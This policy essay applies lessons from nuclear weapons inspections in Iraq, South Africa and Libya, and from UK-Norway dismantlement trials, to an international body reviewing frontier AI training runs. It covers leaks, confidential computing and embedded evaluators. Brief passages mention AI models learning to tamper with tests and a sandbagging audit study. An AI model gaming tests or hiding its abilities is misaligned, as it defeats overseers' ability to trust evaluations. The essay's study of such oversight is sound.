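A team without inspectors from nuclear-armed states would probably have found the programme anyway, but later. Nobody needed secret knowledge to see that Tarmiya used too much electricity, and the defector named the process. Iraq had started from unclassified data on the Manhattan Project. Knowledge of particle accelerators, Davis's field, was also useful, and many countries without nuclear weapons have experts in it.

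In *Iraq's calutrons*, Gsponer (2001) claims to have worked out Iraq's plan in 1979 at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where Iraqi engineers had repeatedly approached one of his colleagues. Several CERN scientists attacked his account, and his detailed report appeared only after the war, so it is weak evidence of what he knew in 1979. But CERN certainly had people who could have recognised a calutron if shown one.

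Experts from weapon states overlooked things too. Davis and Kay write that intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts had all missed electromagnetic enrichment before the war. Some experts found it hard to believe even after inspectors had begun to uncover it. The calutron veterans were useful because they had worked with the machines and could still recognise the process, which had changed little in 46 years.

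Without the veterans, the inspectors would have lost time while Iraq was burying equipment and burning records. The reconnaissance photographs were probably harder to replace than the veterans' expertise. A team of Swiss and Swedish physicists might have understood the magnets, but without the photographs they would not have known which compound the magnets were in.

The inspectors soon had weapon secrets to protect. In September 1991 a team of 45 found reports in Baghdad on the design of an implosion bomb, which uses explosives to squeeze nuclear material until it detonates. Iraqi guards then held the team in a parking lot for four days over other records it had seized. The inspectors had no fax machine, so they read some documents to headquarters over the telephone. The line was not secure, and inspection teams included people from up to 17 countries, so bomb designs could have spread.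 Kelley (2023), who worked as an inspector in Iraq, South Africa and Libya, gives six lessons in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, including that security must meet the standard of classified work.

### How UNSCOM became useful to spies

UNSCOM depended on governments for almost everything. In *Yale-UN Oral History Interview*, its spokesman, Buchanan (2001), explained that governments supplied the professional staff and paid their salaries. The UN paid the support staff and gave inspectors in Iraq about $100 a day for hotels and other local costs. Buchanan got his job when an acquaintance at the British Foreign Office offered it to him and said the Foreign Office would pay. Governments also lent helicopters, computers and an American U-2 spy plane.

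To find Iraq's weapons, UNSCOM had to learn how Iraq was hiding them. The security services that hid weapons and documents also protected Saddam Hussein, so the same intercepted message could help inspectors find a document store and the US Air Force choose a target.

The Clinton administration confirmed in early 1999 that it had installed equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept coded radio messages from these services. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* cites a Washington Post report that the United States passed on the material relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that American officials described the intelligence they received as a by-product of inspections and denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam.

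A second operation is less certain. In 1996 American technicians installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* recounts a Washington Post report that the technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment to listen to Iraqi military commanders. That information was unrelated to UNSCOM's mandate. The White House and State Department refused to comment directly, while UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his predecessor, Rolf Ekeus, denied knowing about the operation.

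Former officials also disagree about who controlled the operation that Washington did acknowledge. In a press report archived by Global Policy Forum, Ekeus said UN inspectors had run it. Scott Ritter, an American former inspector, agreed about the early years but said the United States took over in April 1998 with Butler's approval. Ritter also claimed that nine CIA officers were on an inspection team during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organised the coup. CBS News noted that he did not provide proof for all his claims. Sources in the UN secretary-general's office told reporters that the intercepts had helped Washington choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes. The inspectors left just before the strikes, and Iraq never let UNSCOM back in.

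If the Washington Post's account is right, the most damaging staff on loan were the technicians who maintained the cameras. An AI review body could choose its reviewers carefully and still be compromised by whoever installs its computers.

### What changed when the UN hired its own inspectors

A panel under the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim recommended in March 1999 that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible. That December, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Hans Blix, a Swede who had run the IAEA. The table draws on UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, Buchanan, and Blix (2000) in *The Role of International Monitoring, Inspection and Verification*.

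| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Who employed the inspectors | Nearly always their governments | The UN, on fixed-term or short contracts |
| Funding | Gifts and frozen Iraqi assets, later Iraqi oil revenue | Iraqi oil revenue |
| Training | Three days for chief inspectors, none for others | Several weeks for everyone |
| Equipment | Mostly from governments | Mostly its own |
| Electronic eavesdropping | Yes, with American equipment | None, according to Blix |

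By late 2002 UNMOVIC had a team of about 270 people from 44 countries, including 27 Americans, 25 French, 22 Russians and 13 Britons, according to Mail & Guardian's *Blix will try to keep spies out of his team* (2002). Governments had put forward about half of them, but the UN paid them all. Blix promised to dismiss anyone caught spying but told Iraq's foreign minister that "we can never guarantee that we have not been infiltrated". UNMOVIC still accepted tips from intelligence agencies. Blix expected inspectors to keep confidential anything they happened to learn about Iraq's conventional forces.

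The new rules left UNMOVIC with less experienced staff. Only a quarter of the 2002 team had worked for UNSCOM. UNMOVIC wrote that few people anywhere had hands-on experience of producing chemical and biological agents in bulk and loading them into weapons, and that those people came from very few states. Its field teams and analysts competed for the experienced staff it had. Political pressure made the shortage worse. In July 2000 the Washington Institute reported that some Security Council members who wanted to placate Iraq had pressed Blix not to assign experienced arms control specialists. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, warned in March 2003 that the new rules on recruitment and intelligence might hinder inspections.

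But UNMOVIC found that many governments sent UNSCOM their best people only in the early years and later offered less experienced staff. Inspectors on loan were often unavailable for a second visit, so newcomers spent much of their time learning about sites that earlier inspectors already knew. UNMOVIC's better training came partly from its hiring rules and partly from having two years to prepare before Iraq let it in.

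UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months. It found no stockpiles of banned chemical or biological weapons, and Kelley writes that the IAEA thoroughly documented the absence of a nuclear programme. American-led searches after the March 2003 invasion found no such stockpiles or active nuclear programme either. The less experienced inspectors were therefore broadly right, although Iraq had little to hide by then, which made this an easier test than in 1991.

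UNMOVIC believed its wide mix of nationalities made it impossible for Iraq to accuse every team of a hidden agenda. But the inspectors lacked that credibility with the United States, which went to war before they had finished. Similarly, if an AI review body became more independent of the United States to satisfy China, American officials might trust its findings less.

### Two men in a South African vault

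South Africa built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh, and secretly dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme in March 1993 and invited the IAEA to examine what was left. The agency had never verified the dismantling of a nuclear weapon before, according to NonProArchive's *South Africa* (2023). By then, the Nuclear Weapon Archive reports, the South Africans had shredded most of the classified documents and destroyed the sensitive components or damaged them beyond repair.

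Demetrius Perricos, the Greek official who led the IAEA team in South Africa, described its work in an interview in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, from the American government laboratory PNNL. South Africa did not want nuclear weapon experts to see its designs. It let Perricos see the remaining records because he was head of the team, and allowed him to bring one other person. According to the transcript, that person could have come from a weapon state, but the records were in Afrikaans, so Perricos chose a Norwegian colleague who knew Dutch, a similar language.

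The two men spent about four days in the vault. South Africa had kept some parts from each bomb and a numbered list of what had gone into it, so the men could match the parts to the records without understanding how the bomb worked. Perricos said he was not a weapons expert. Their notes went into the safe of the IAEA's director general. The inspectors then took truckloads of the programme's records into the desert and burned them, though Perricos could not rule out that copies survived.

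Weapons experts still had a role outside the vault. Kelley, a former engineer in the American weapons programme, was a key member of the IAEA's South Africa team, according to the introduction to Kelley (2020). His later paper says that the agency could not verify the development and destruction of weapons on its own. The South African case is therefore poor evidence that a team can do without such experts, but it does show that others can read the most sensitive papers.

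The best evidence came from the uranium. South Africa had kept 15 years of operating records for its enrichment plants, and IAEA staff went through them with hand calculators to work out how much enriched uranium the plants could have made. The records had to stay in the country, but the inspectors could take samples, which the FBI and agencies from other countries used to confirm the dates of the ink and paper. Perricos said South Africa had far more enriched uranium than its research reactor could need, so the IAEA would have had to raise the question of weapons even if de Klerk had said nothing. Inspectors from any state could do this work, because it revealed nothing about how to build a bomb.

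### Libya's sealed drawings

When Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear programme, it had a nearly complete set of instructions for making a bomb but was years away from having one. The instructions had come from a smuggling network led by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, and officials and arms experts told HeraldNet (2004) that the design was originally Chinese. According to the Congressional Research Service, Libya told the IAEA that nobody in the country was competent to assess the design.

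The Acronym Institute reported that Britain and the United States received copies of the documents before the IAEA visited Libya in December 2003. In January 2004 the drawings were in Washington under seal, and American experts were due to open them with UN officials present, according to VOA's *Libya Hands Over Nuclear Weapons Design to UN* (2004). The seals could show that nobody had opened the package after inspectors closed it, but not who had read the contents earlier.

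IAEA member states agreed that two inspectors from two weapon states, both with suitable security clearances, would study the design for the agency. Kelley writes that the two inspectors used what they had read to look for equipment in Libya that could have made the parts. An IAEA report from May 2004 lists the sites the agency visited to assess Libya's ability to develop weapons. Other inspectors could check nuclear material and centrifuges without the drawings, and the IAEA had its own centrifuge experts by then from its work in Iraq. But these other inspectors had to trust their two colleagues' judgement of the design because nobody could show them the evidence.

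This arrangement was tolerable because the United States had built far better weapons, so its experts had little to learn from an old Chinese design. The greater danger was that copies would reach a state without nuclear weapons, and sealing one set of papers did little to prevent that. The Los Angeles Times' *Details told of Libya's nuclear bid* reported in 2008 that most of the sensitive documents about enrichment and weapon design were being put into electronic form, which made them easy to email or carry on a memory stick.

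Some of the network's files turned up in Switzerland, where prosecutors were investigating a family of engineers who had worked for Khan. The Swiss government had the files shredded in 2007 under IAEA supervision, saying that they included bomb plans and were too dangerous to keep. About a year later, copies were found in the prosecutors' archives, which showed that a neutral state trying to protect the secret had lost track of where it was.

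### Britain and Norway rehearse a dismantling

Checking a modern warhead is harder for outsiders, because they must not learn the host's weapon secrets. In 2007 Britain and Norway began to study whether inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons could confirm that a nuclear-armed state had taken a warhead apart.

In June 2009, Britain and Norway tried out their ideas in Norway with the roles reversed. Norwegians played the hosts, from an imaginary weapon state called Torland, and Britons played inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium, so the Norwegians could learn nothing about a real bomb. The inspectors could not watch the hosts take the mock weapon apart, so they sealed and tagged its containers and checked the rooms before and after the work to make sure the hosts had not swapped it or removed any of the radioactive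 material.

Britain and Norway also developed an information barrier, a device that processes secret data and shows inspectors only an agreed result. It measured gamma rays, which can reveal details of a warhead, but displayed only a green or red light. The version for plutonium would check whether the material was weapons-grade. The hosts had to be sure that the device would not store or send the measurements, and the inspectors needed evidence that the hosts had not rigged it to turn green. The two countries therefore designed it together and kept it simple enough for both to examine.

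In a second exercise, held in Britain in 2010, the Norwegians played the inspectors under security restrictions like those at a working weapons site. The partners concluded that a host could give foreign inspectors useful access without revealing its weapon designs, and that inspectors could use seals and tags to track an object through each stage of dismantling.

The inspectors were least confident at the start of the process, because they had no independent proof that the object the hosts called a warhead was one. If it was a dummy, the seals would prove only that the hosts had dismantled a dummy. A green light for weapons-grade plutonium would reduce the doubt, but a lump of plutonium in a box could trigger the same light. To be sure, the inspectors would need to know more about what a real warhead looks like, which the hosts had to conceal.

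The exercises were also easier than a real inspection would be. Britain and Norway are NATO allies, they planned the trials together, and neither would lose anything if the other cheated. The United States and Sweden joined the work in 2015, but nobody has tried these methods on real warheads under a treaty between rivals.

### What carries over to AI

Most of these inspections checked whether a country had weapons it had promised not to have. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, distinguishes this from checking whether a rival is staying within agreed limits, and complains that AI researchers often mix up the two. In Iraq and Libya, the inspected country was far behind the states that lent the experts. A similar arrangement might suit a Chinese developer that trails the American ones, but not the leading developer, because no outside expert already knows its newest methods. The British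 and Norwegian problem is closer to the leading developer's case.

Nuclear inspectors could often avoid learning how weapons were designed because they could track the material instead. Baker points out that getting the uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in making a bomb, and that both materials are rare and give off radiation. The amount that matters also stays about the same. For decades the IAEA has treated 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. Computing power is the nearest equivalent in AI, but if training becomes three times more efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 10^25 in two years. The review body would have to keep lowering its computing limit, and it could not know by how much without learning something about the new methods.

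South Africa is a more useful model. Perricos and his colleague could match parts to a list without knowing how a bomb worked, and a reviewer could similarly confirm that a developer had trained a model with the code it declared, without reading that code. This would leave the British and Norwegian gap, because the check would show that the code was the same from start to finish, but somebody would still have to judge whether it was dangerous.

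The equipment would need better protection than it had in Iraq. UNMOVIC encrypted some of its messages with a system that a member state had helped provide, and accepted that the most capable intelligence agencies could probably read them. That was good enough to keep the messages from Iraq. An AI review body would be keeping training details from the American and Chinese agencies themselves, so a system supplied by either government would raise the same doubts as Crypto AG's machines.

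Unlike bomb designs, AI methods go out of date. The IAEA had to treat South Africa's records as dangerous indefinitely, but a training method may be worth little to a rival after a year or two. Keeping reviewers employed by the review body for a year after they see a method would therefore protect much of its value from those who planned to take it to their next job, but it would not stop a reviewer from passing the method to their government immediately.

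Googin could still recognise a calutron plant 47 years after he started work at Oak Ridge, but AI reviewers' expertise would go out of date much faster. An information barrier for AI would also go out of date. Plutonium gives off the same radiation every year, but a program written to detect dangerous AI methods could miss a new one, and only someone who understood the new method could update the program.

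## Can a mixed team be organised so that fewer people see the secrets?

A rival expert can help with a review without reading much of what the developer wants to keep secret. The Chinese expert whom the body wants for the run in California knows which mistakes developers make, which questions expose them and which answers sound wrong. If her colleagues read the secret material, the American government might let her join a team it would otherwise bar her from. Dividing the work makes a review slower and more complicated, so it is worth doing only if it lets someone join who otherwise could not.

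### One training run, divided three ways

Suppose the developer is planning the later phase of training, which will use millions of programming tasks that software will score. The body chooses the Chinese expert, two Americans, and one reviewer each from Switzerland, Brazil and Kazakhstan. All six read a short declaration of the run's size and purpose. What each reviewer sees after that depends on how the body divides the work.

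| Step | Rival expert writes the questions | Home reviewers read, others check a sample | Rival expert on call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the visit | Chinese expert writes questions and tests | Chinese and American members supply random numbers that pick the sample | Chinese expert has only the declaration |
| At the site | Swiss, Brazilian and Kazakh members read code, settings and logs | Americans read everything; Swiss and Chinese members read 5% of the records | Swiss, Brazilian and Kazakh members read code, settings and logs |
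| If something looks wrong | Chinese expert gets short answers that the developer has checked | Swiss member asks for more records | Chinese expert reads an extract on the disputed point |

In the first arrangement, the Chinese expert might ask whether the scoring software runs the model's programs or only reads the model's account of them, and how often earlier models passed tests by tampering with the tests. She can write these questions without seeing any secrets, because engineers everywhere know that models can learn to cheat on tests. The Swiss reviewer looks for the answers in the scoring code, and the developer checks that the answers reveal no more than the questions require.

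Well-prepared questions could also reduce the number of neutral specialists the body needs. The middle case described earlier assumed three people with frontier experience on every team. If the questions let one experienced reader and two less experienced colleagues do the same work, the body would need 10 specialists with frontier experience from third states instead of 30.

The weak point is that answers to follow-up questions can reveal secrets. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the range of possibilities, so ten answers can identify a setting's exact value from about a thousand options (2^10 = 1,024). The body could limit follow-up questions, but investigators often find problems by asking them. The neutral readers may also overlook a strange number because nobody thought to ask about it.

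In the second arrangement, American reviewers do most of the reading, and others check a sample because China would suspect the Americans of leniency. Suppose the developer has 1,000 experiment records and the Americans have ignored problems in ten of them. A sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a sample of 200 has about an 89% chance. But if only one record has a problem, a sample of 50 has a 5% chance of including it. Sampling is therefore much more likely to detect repeated leniency than a single ignored problem.

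The Chinese expert would also read one record in twenty, and one of those might contain the developer's best idea. The Swiss reviewer could instead check the sample alone, while the Chinese expert only supplied the random numbers used to select it. That would stop the Americans from influencing which records are chosen, but it would waste the Chinese expert's skills.

In the third arrangement, she might spend two days on a few pages instead of 40 days at the site. But reviewers are most likely to disagree about something new, so those few pages could be the most valuable. She would also learn from the call itself where the difficulty lies. METR (2026), an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, similarly warns its staff that even confirming they have no access to something gives away information. If the body also called in specialists on routine points, a call would reveal less,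 but the specialists would see more material.

Writing the questions is probably the best job for the Chinese expert, since she can do most of it before anyone opens a file. Home reviewers would help more with the body's staffing problem, because they could do most of the reading on both American and Chinese runs. Washington would then have to accept Chinese readers in Hangzhou, even though the Chinese government could press them to approve a run.

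### What inspectors gave up seeing at centrifuge plants

Some arms control rules already allow some members of a team more access than others. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host facing a challenge inspection may cover equipment, log off computers and, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. The longest experience with such limits, known as managed access, comes from plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges.

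The owners of these plants had good reason to worry about visitors. In 1974 Abdul Qadeer Khan, who later led the network that supplied Libya, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco. He spent 16 days at Urenco's plant in Almelo translating German centrifuge documents. The next year he went home to Pakistan, which used European designs in its bomb programme.

Inspectors had to avoid learning the centrifuge designs while checking that a plant was producing only reactor fuel. An operator can make bomb material by changing the pipes between groups of centrifuges or by feeding enriched uranium through them again. Inspectors who stayed outside the centrifuge halls could weigh the declared uranium going in and out, but they might miss uranium the operator hadn't declared.

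The Hexapartite Safeguards Project worked out a compromise between 1980 and 1983. Its members were the United States, Japan, Australia, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, along with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. Inspectors could enter the halls without advance warning a limited number of times a year. The operator had to let them in within two hours of a request, which was enough time to cover sensitive equipment but not to rebuild the pipework and hide the evidence.

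Inspectors gave up moving freely and studying the machines closely. They followed an agreed route and looked for changed pipes or unexpected equipment for removing uranium. Elsewhere in the plant they weighed containers and took samples. From the 1990s they also wiped surfaces with cloths, because stray particles can show, even long afterwards, how highly a plant has enriched uranium.

The panels at Brazil's Resende plant limited what inspectors could see more strictly, and the IAEA worried that someone could divert uranium behind the panels. The settlement let inspectors see the pipes, valves and connections but not the centrifuges. Some outside experts suspected that Brazil was hiding that it had borrowed from Urenco's designs, but the inspectors could do their job without finding out whether this was true.

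Such limits let inspectors of many nationalities enter the halls without learning much about building a centrifuge. A Chinese reviewer could similarly count a Californian developer's chips, follow the cables between them and compare power use with the declared training run. Limited access works less well for judging danger. Inspectors at Resende knew what a forbidden connection would look like, but a dangerous training method may look much like a harmless one until someone reads it.

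### Could a machine read the secrets instead?

Software could read some of the secret material in place of human inspectors. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that code has an advantage over people because all sides can examine every byte of it and prove that it keeps and sends nothing beyond an agreed result.

One way to build such an information barrier is confidential computing, which Nvidia's recent AI chips support. The hardware protects data while it is in use and signs a statement showing which program is running. The developer supplies its model and the evaluator its tests, and both check that the program is the one they agreed on. The program then releases only the score. This hides the weights from the evaluator and the tests from the developer, so the developer cannot train a model to pass them.

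The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic tested this approach and showed that organisations can inspect the same code, run it on their combined private data and learn only the result. Harack thinks developers and evaluators could use the method at scale now. But the test doesn't provide evidence that a program could judge a training plan, or that the hardware could withstand an attack by a government.

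Harack himself doubts that current systems would survive a determined American or Chinese attack. In October 2025, academic researchers with physical access to a machine broke such a system using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They intercepted data moving between the processor and its memory and extracted keys that Intel chips use to sign attestations. In an AI review, whoever controls the building has that kind of access.

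For the most sensitive secrets, Harack proposes a secure data centre that both sides oversee. During the run, the developer's hardware would produce a cryptographic commitment, a digital fingerprint that identifies data without revealing it. The developer would later bring the data to the shared centre. The fingerprint would show whether the data was the original, and an agreed program would check the data against the rules. The two governments would still have to decide where to put the centre and who could touch the machines.

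Another design would keep the data at the developer's site. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, still a working draft, describes simple devices on the network cables that record fingerprints of the traffic. The inspecting side picks some fingerprints at random, the developer loads the matching data into isolated machines, and those machines release only an answer in an agreed form. Several machines from different makers repeat the calculation, so neither side has to trust the other's chips. The system should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

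People would still have to guard the machines and check the wiring. The draft suggests that a host could insist on inspectors from diverse backgrounds who watch each other. They would see cables and sealed equipment rather than training details, so Chinese engineers could work in California and Americans in Hangzhou. Rival experts could write and examine the checking program. Someone would have to investigate each failed check, which might mean cheating or a hardware error.

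The main objection to Harack's argument is that a program can safely discard everything except the result only if its designers know in advance what result they want. Much of a review is less predictable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that a developer's employees "help you find your blind spots". A fixed list of checks would miss anything its writers had overlooked.

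An AI model on an isolated machine, suggested earlier as a way to save reviewers' time, could also do some of this open-ended work. It could give a short verdict, and the host could then wipe the machine. Erasing the model's data would be as reliable as with other software, because it depends on the machine and not on how well the model reasons. The verdict would still need human judgement, since nobody can prove from a model's weights that it will recognise a dangerous plan.

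### What outside evaluators see at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI began embedding outside evaluators in late 2026, and the terms give some idea of what developers will accept. Anthropic, which went further, gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish some safety-relevant information, such as commercially sensitive details of training and computing power. Evaluators can study this information and publish their conclusions.

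Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (roughly, "Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood with employee-level access") that these categories include information about model architectures. Anthropic decides what falls into each category, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

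METR's November assessment was an early test of these terms. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that mattered most to those conclusions, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew on much less material, relying only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but removed nothing. Two reviews are too few to establish a pattern, but evaluators who see more secrets will naturally write reports with more to remove.

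In METR's work at Anthropic, American evaluators read an American company's secrets, as in the arrangement with home reviewers, but nobody else checks a sample. Outsiders mostly have to trust the evaluators' account of what the evidence shows. That may satisfy American readers who know METR's record, but Chinese officials would probably want someone they had chosen to check at least part of the evidence.

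OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September its chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced work with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the projects. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further terms.

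| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Approved staff for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Publication | No veto; redactions in set categories | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

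Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. NPR reported that if anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Von Arx said none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

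These limits protect secrets, but some also protect the company from embarrassment. A reviewer who can speak only to approved employees may never meet an engineer who is worried about the run. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. This makes sense for a security flaw, but in licensing a long delay could let a developer continue a dangerous run while it argued about the report.

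Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI can ask for redactions in the public report, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version. An international review body could similarly give its full findings to a few people whom both governments had accepted and send a shorter version to its member states.

Nationality does not appear in the published terms that Transluce describes, or in METR's account of how it protects confidential information. METR conducts background and reference checks when it hires. OpenAI must approve each embedded member of Transluce's staff, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It could therefore turn away a Chinese citizen on security grounds without publishing a rule on nationality. Apollo was founded in London, so foreign roots do not disqualify an organisation, though Britain is a close American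 ally. These arrangements do not show how either company would treat a reviewer whom the Chinese government had helped to choose.

The published rules focus more on money and independence. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, and Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

METR restricts confidential information by project. Researchers refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only those who work on its evaluation can see its outputs. In training, everyone also practises answering awkward questions. A review body could easily copy these rules, and they would limit what one disloyal employee could reveal. They fit the principles Hurel and colleagues recommend, which include giving evaluators only the access they need and ending it on time.

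Outsiders also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to publicly available models in March and ran up charges. In May attackers, possibly the same ones, probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An international body holding files from several competing developers would be a much more attractive target, which is a good reason to leave most of those files at the developers' sites.

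### What happens when a reviewer leaves?

Even on a carefully divided team, a few people will have read the secrets, and most of them will eventually want another job. A cooling-off period stops them from joining a competitor for a set time. OpenAI lists such periods among its protocols for embedded assessors. Developers also impose them on their own staff. Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing employees in Britain on the payroll for up to a year to stop them from joining rivals.

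There is some evidence that limits on changing jobs reduce moves, though the effect may be modest. In 1985, Michigan began to allow agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming found that inventors there then changed jobs about 8% less often, relative to inventors in states that still did not enforce such agreements. The effect was stronger for narrow specialists, whom frontier reviewers probably resemble. But the researchers measured job moves, not leaks, and a person can pass on a secret without changing jobs.

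Paying people during the cooling-off period would make the rule easier to accept. If the body's 30 specialists served three-year terms, about ten would leave each year. Paying each of them $1 million for the year would cost $10 million, a third of the body's annual salary bill for specialists. The body might also attract better candidates, because they would have an income while barred from frontier work. California's law on cooling-off agreements would make the rule harder to enforce against former reviewers who settled there.

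Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but bank supervision has had failures. Rohit Bansal left the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for Goldman Sachs in 2014. The New York Fed had told him that until February 2015 he could not work on matters involving a bank he had supervised, but Goldman assigned him to advise that bank anyway. He also obtained confidential documents from a former colleague who still worked at the Fed. Goldman paid $50 million to New York's financial regulator, and Bansal pleaded guilty to a minor offence and received probation. Colleagues at Goldman noticed the documents and reported them, which they could not have done if he had relied on memory alone.

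Criminal penalties are harder to enforce across borders. The head of the OPCW can lift the immunity of an employee who leaks secrets so that a national court can try the case, but the court still needs custody of the accused. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, and an appeals court overturned the verdict two years later because he had not properly received the summons. By then he was running Pakistan's enrichment programme. An AI review body could instead withhold part of each reviewer's pay for a few years and cancel it if the reviewer leaked secrets. This would not require extradition, but the body would still have to prove the leak.

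## When does excluding American and Chinese reviewers cost more than it saves?

Divided access, cooling-off periods and withheld pay can make a leak less likely, but they cannot rule one out. A review body would still have to weigh a rival expert's judgement against the secrets she might leak. Nobody knows the true value of either, but a small worked example can show what the decision depends on.

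### A comparison with made-up numbers

The values in this table are illustrations, not estimates. H and S use the same arbitrary unit, so in this example a leak does 3% as much harm as approving a dangerous run.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a proposed run is dangerous | 0.02 |
| D | Share of dangerous runs that the team misses only because it excludes rival experts | 0.2 |
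| H | Harm of approving a dangerous run | 100 |
| L | Added chance of a leak if rival experts take part | 0.1 |
| S | Cost of that leak | 3 |

Excluding rival experts adds p × D × H, or 0.4, in expected harm per run and prevents L × S, or 0.3. Exclusion is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it adds, so with these values the body should let rival experts take part. Exclusion would become the better choice if the harm from a leak rose above 4. At 5, for example, it would prevent 0.5 in expected harm.

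If the body reviewed 40 runs a year, exclusion would let through one extra dangerous run about every six years, while including rival experts in every review would cause about four leaks a year. Governments would constantly suspect leaks but rarely notice a disaster that the experts had prevented, so officials would probably lean towards exclusion even when inclusion would do less harm overall. The arithmetic also somewhat overstates the harm from leaks, because a second leak about the same methods does little extra damage.

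The body could also let the rival expert write the questions without reading the files. Suppose this cuts the chance of a leak to 2%, but the team misses 5% of the dangerous runs it would have caught if she had read everything. The table shows the expected loss per run from leaks and missed dangers.

| Rival expert's role | If a leak costs 3 | If a leak costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | 0.30 | 0.50 |
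| Only writes the questions | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Writing the questions is the best role in both columns. If a leak counts as a loss of 3, this role remains the best until the restriction makes the team miss more than 12% of dangerous runs.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, both governments see whatever the technical body receives, so L is close to 1. Sharing the material would then be worthwhile only if the harm from sharing it were less than 0.4. The harm might be that low under their treaty, which would leave few new methods to leak, but probably not under a body that licensed frontier runs.

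### Which numbers could anyone measure?

Researchers could test D fairly directly by planting flaws in training plans and giving the same plans to two teams, one with rival experts and one without. But if one team caught 80% of the flaws and the other 60%, researchers would need roughly 80 flawed plans per team to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a similar exercise, in which auditors looked for AI models that hid their abilities. With only ten models and one team of auditors, it gave no quantitative guarantees.

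Both governments would also have to trust the people running the tests. Daley recommends agreeing in advance on which threats to test, disclosing who pays, and having others repeat the work. Shih and colleagues discuss how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust.

L is harder to measure because successful leaks usually go undetected. A host could give each reviewer a slightly different version of a harmless detail and watch for any of the versions to turn up elsewhere. This might catch someone who passed on exact figures, but not someone who told a friend that a method had failed.

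The average damage from observed leaks can also be misleading. Suppose 99 out of 100 leaks do 1 unit of damage each, and the other, about a major breakthrough, does 201. The average is 3, but someone who studied 30 random leaks would have a 74% chance of seeing only minor ones and estimating the average at 1.

The least certain inputs are p and H. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. If one run in 500 is dangerous, the loss from excluding American and Chinese reviewers is 0.04 per run, but if one in ten is dangerous, the loss is 2. Better evidence about leaks would not settle a disagreement that large, but a record of problems that reviewers missed and developers later found might narrow it.

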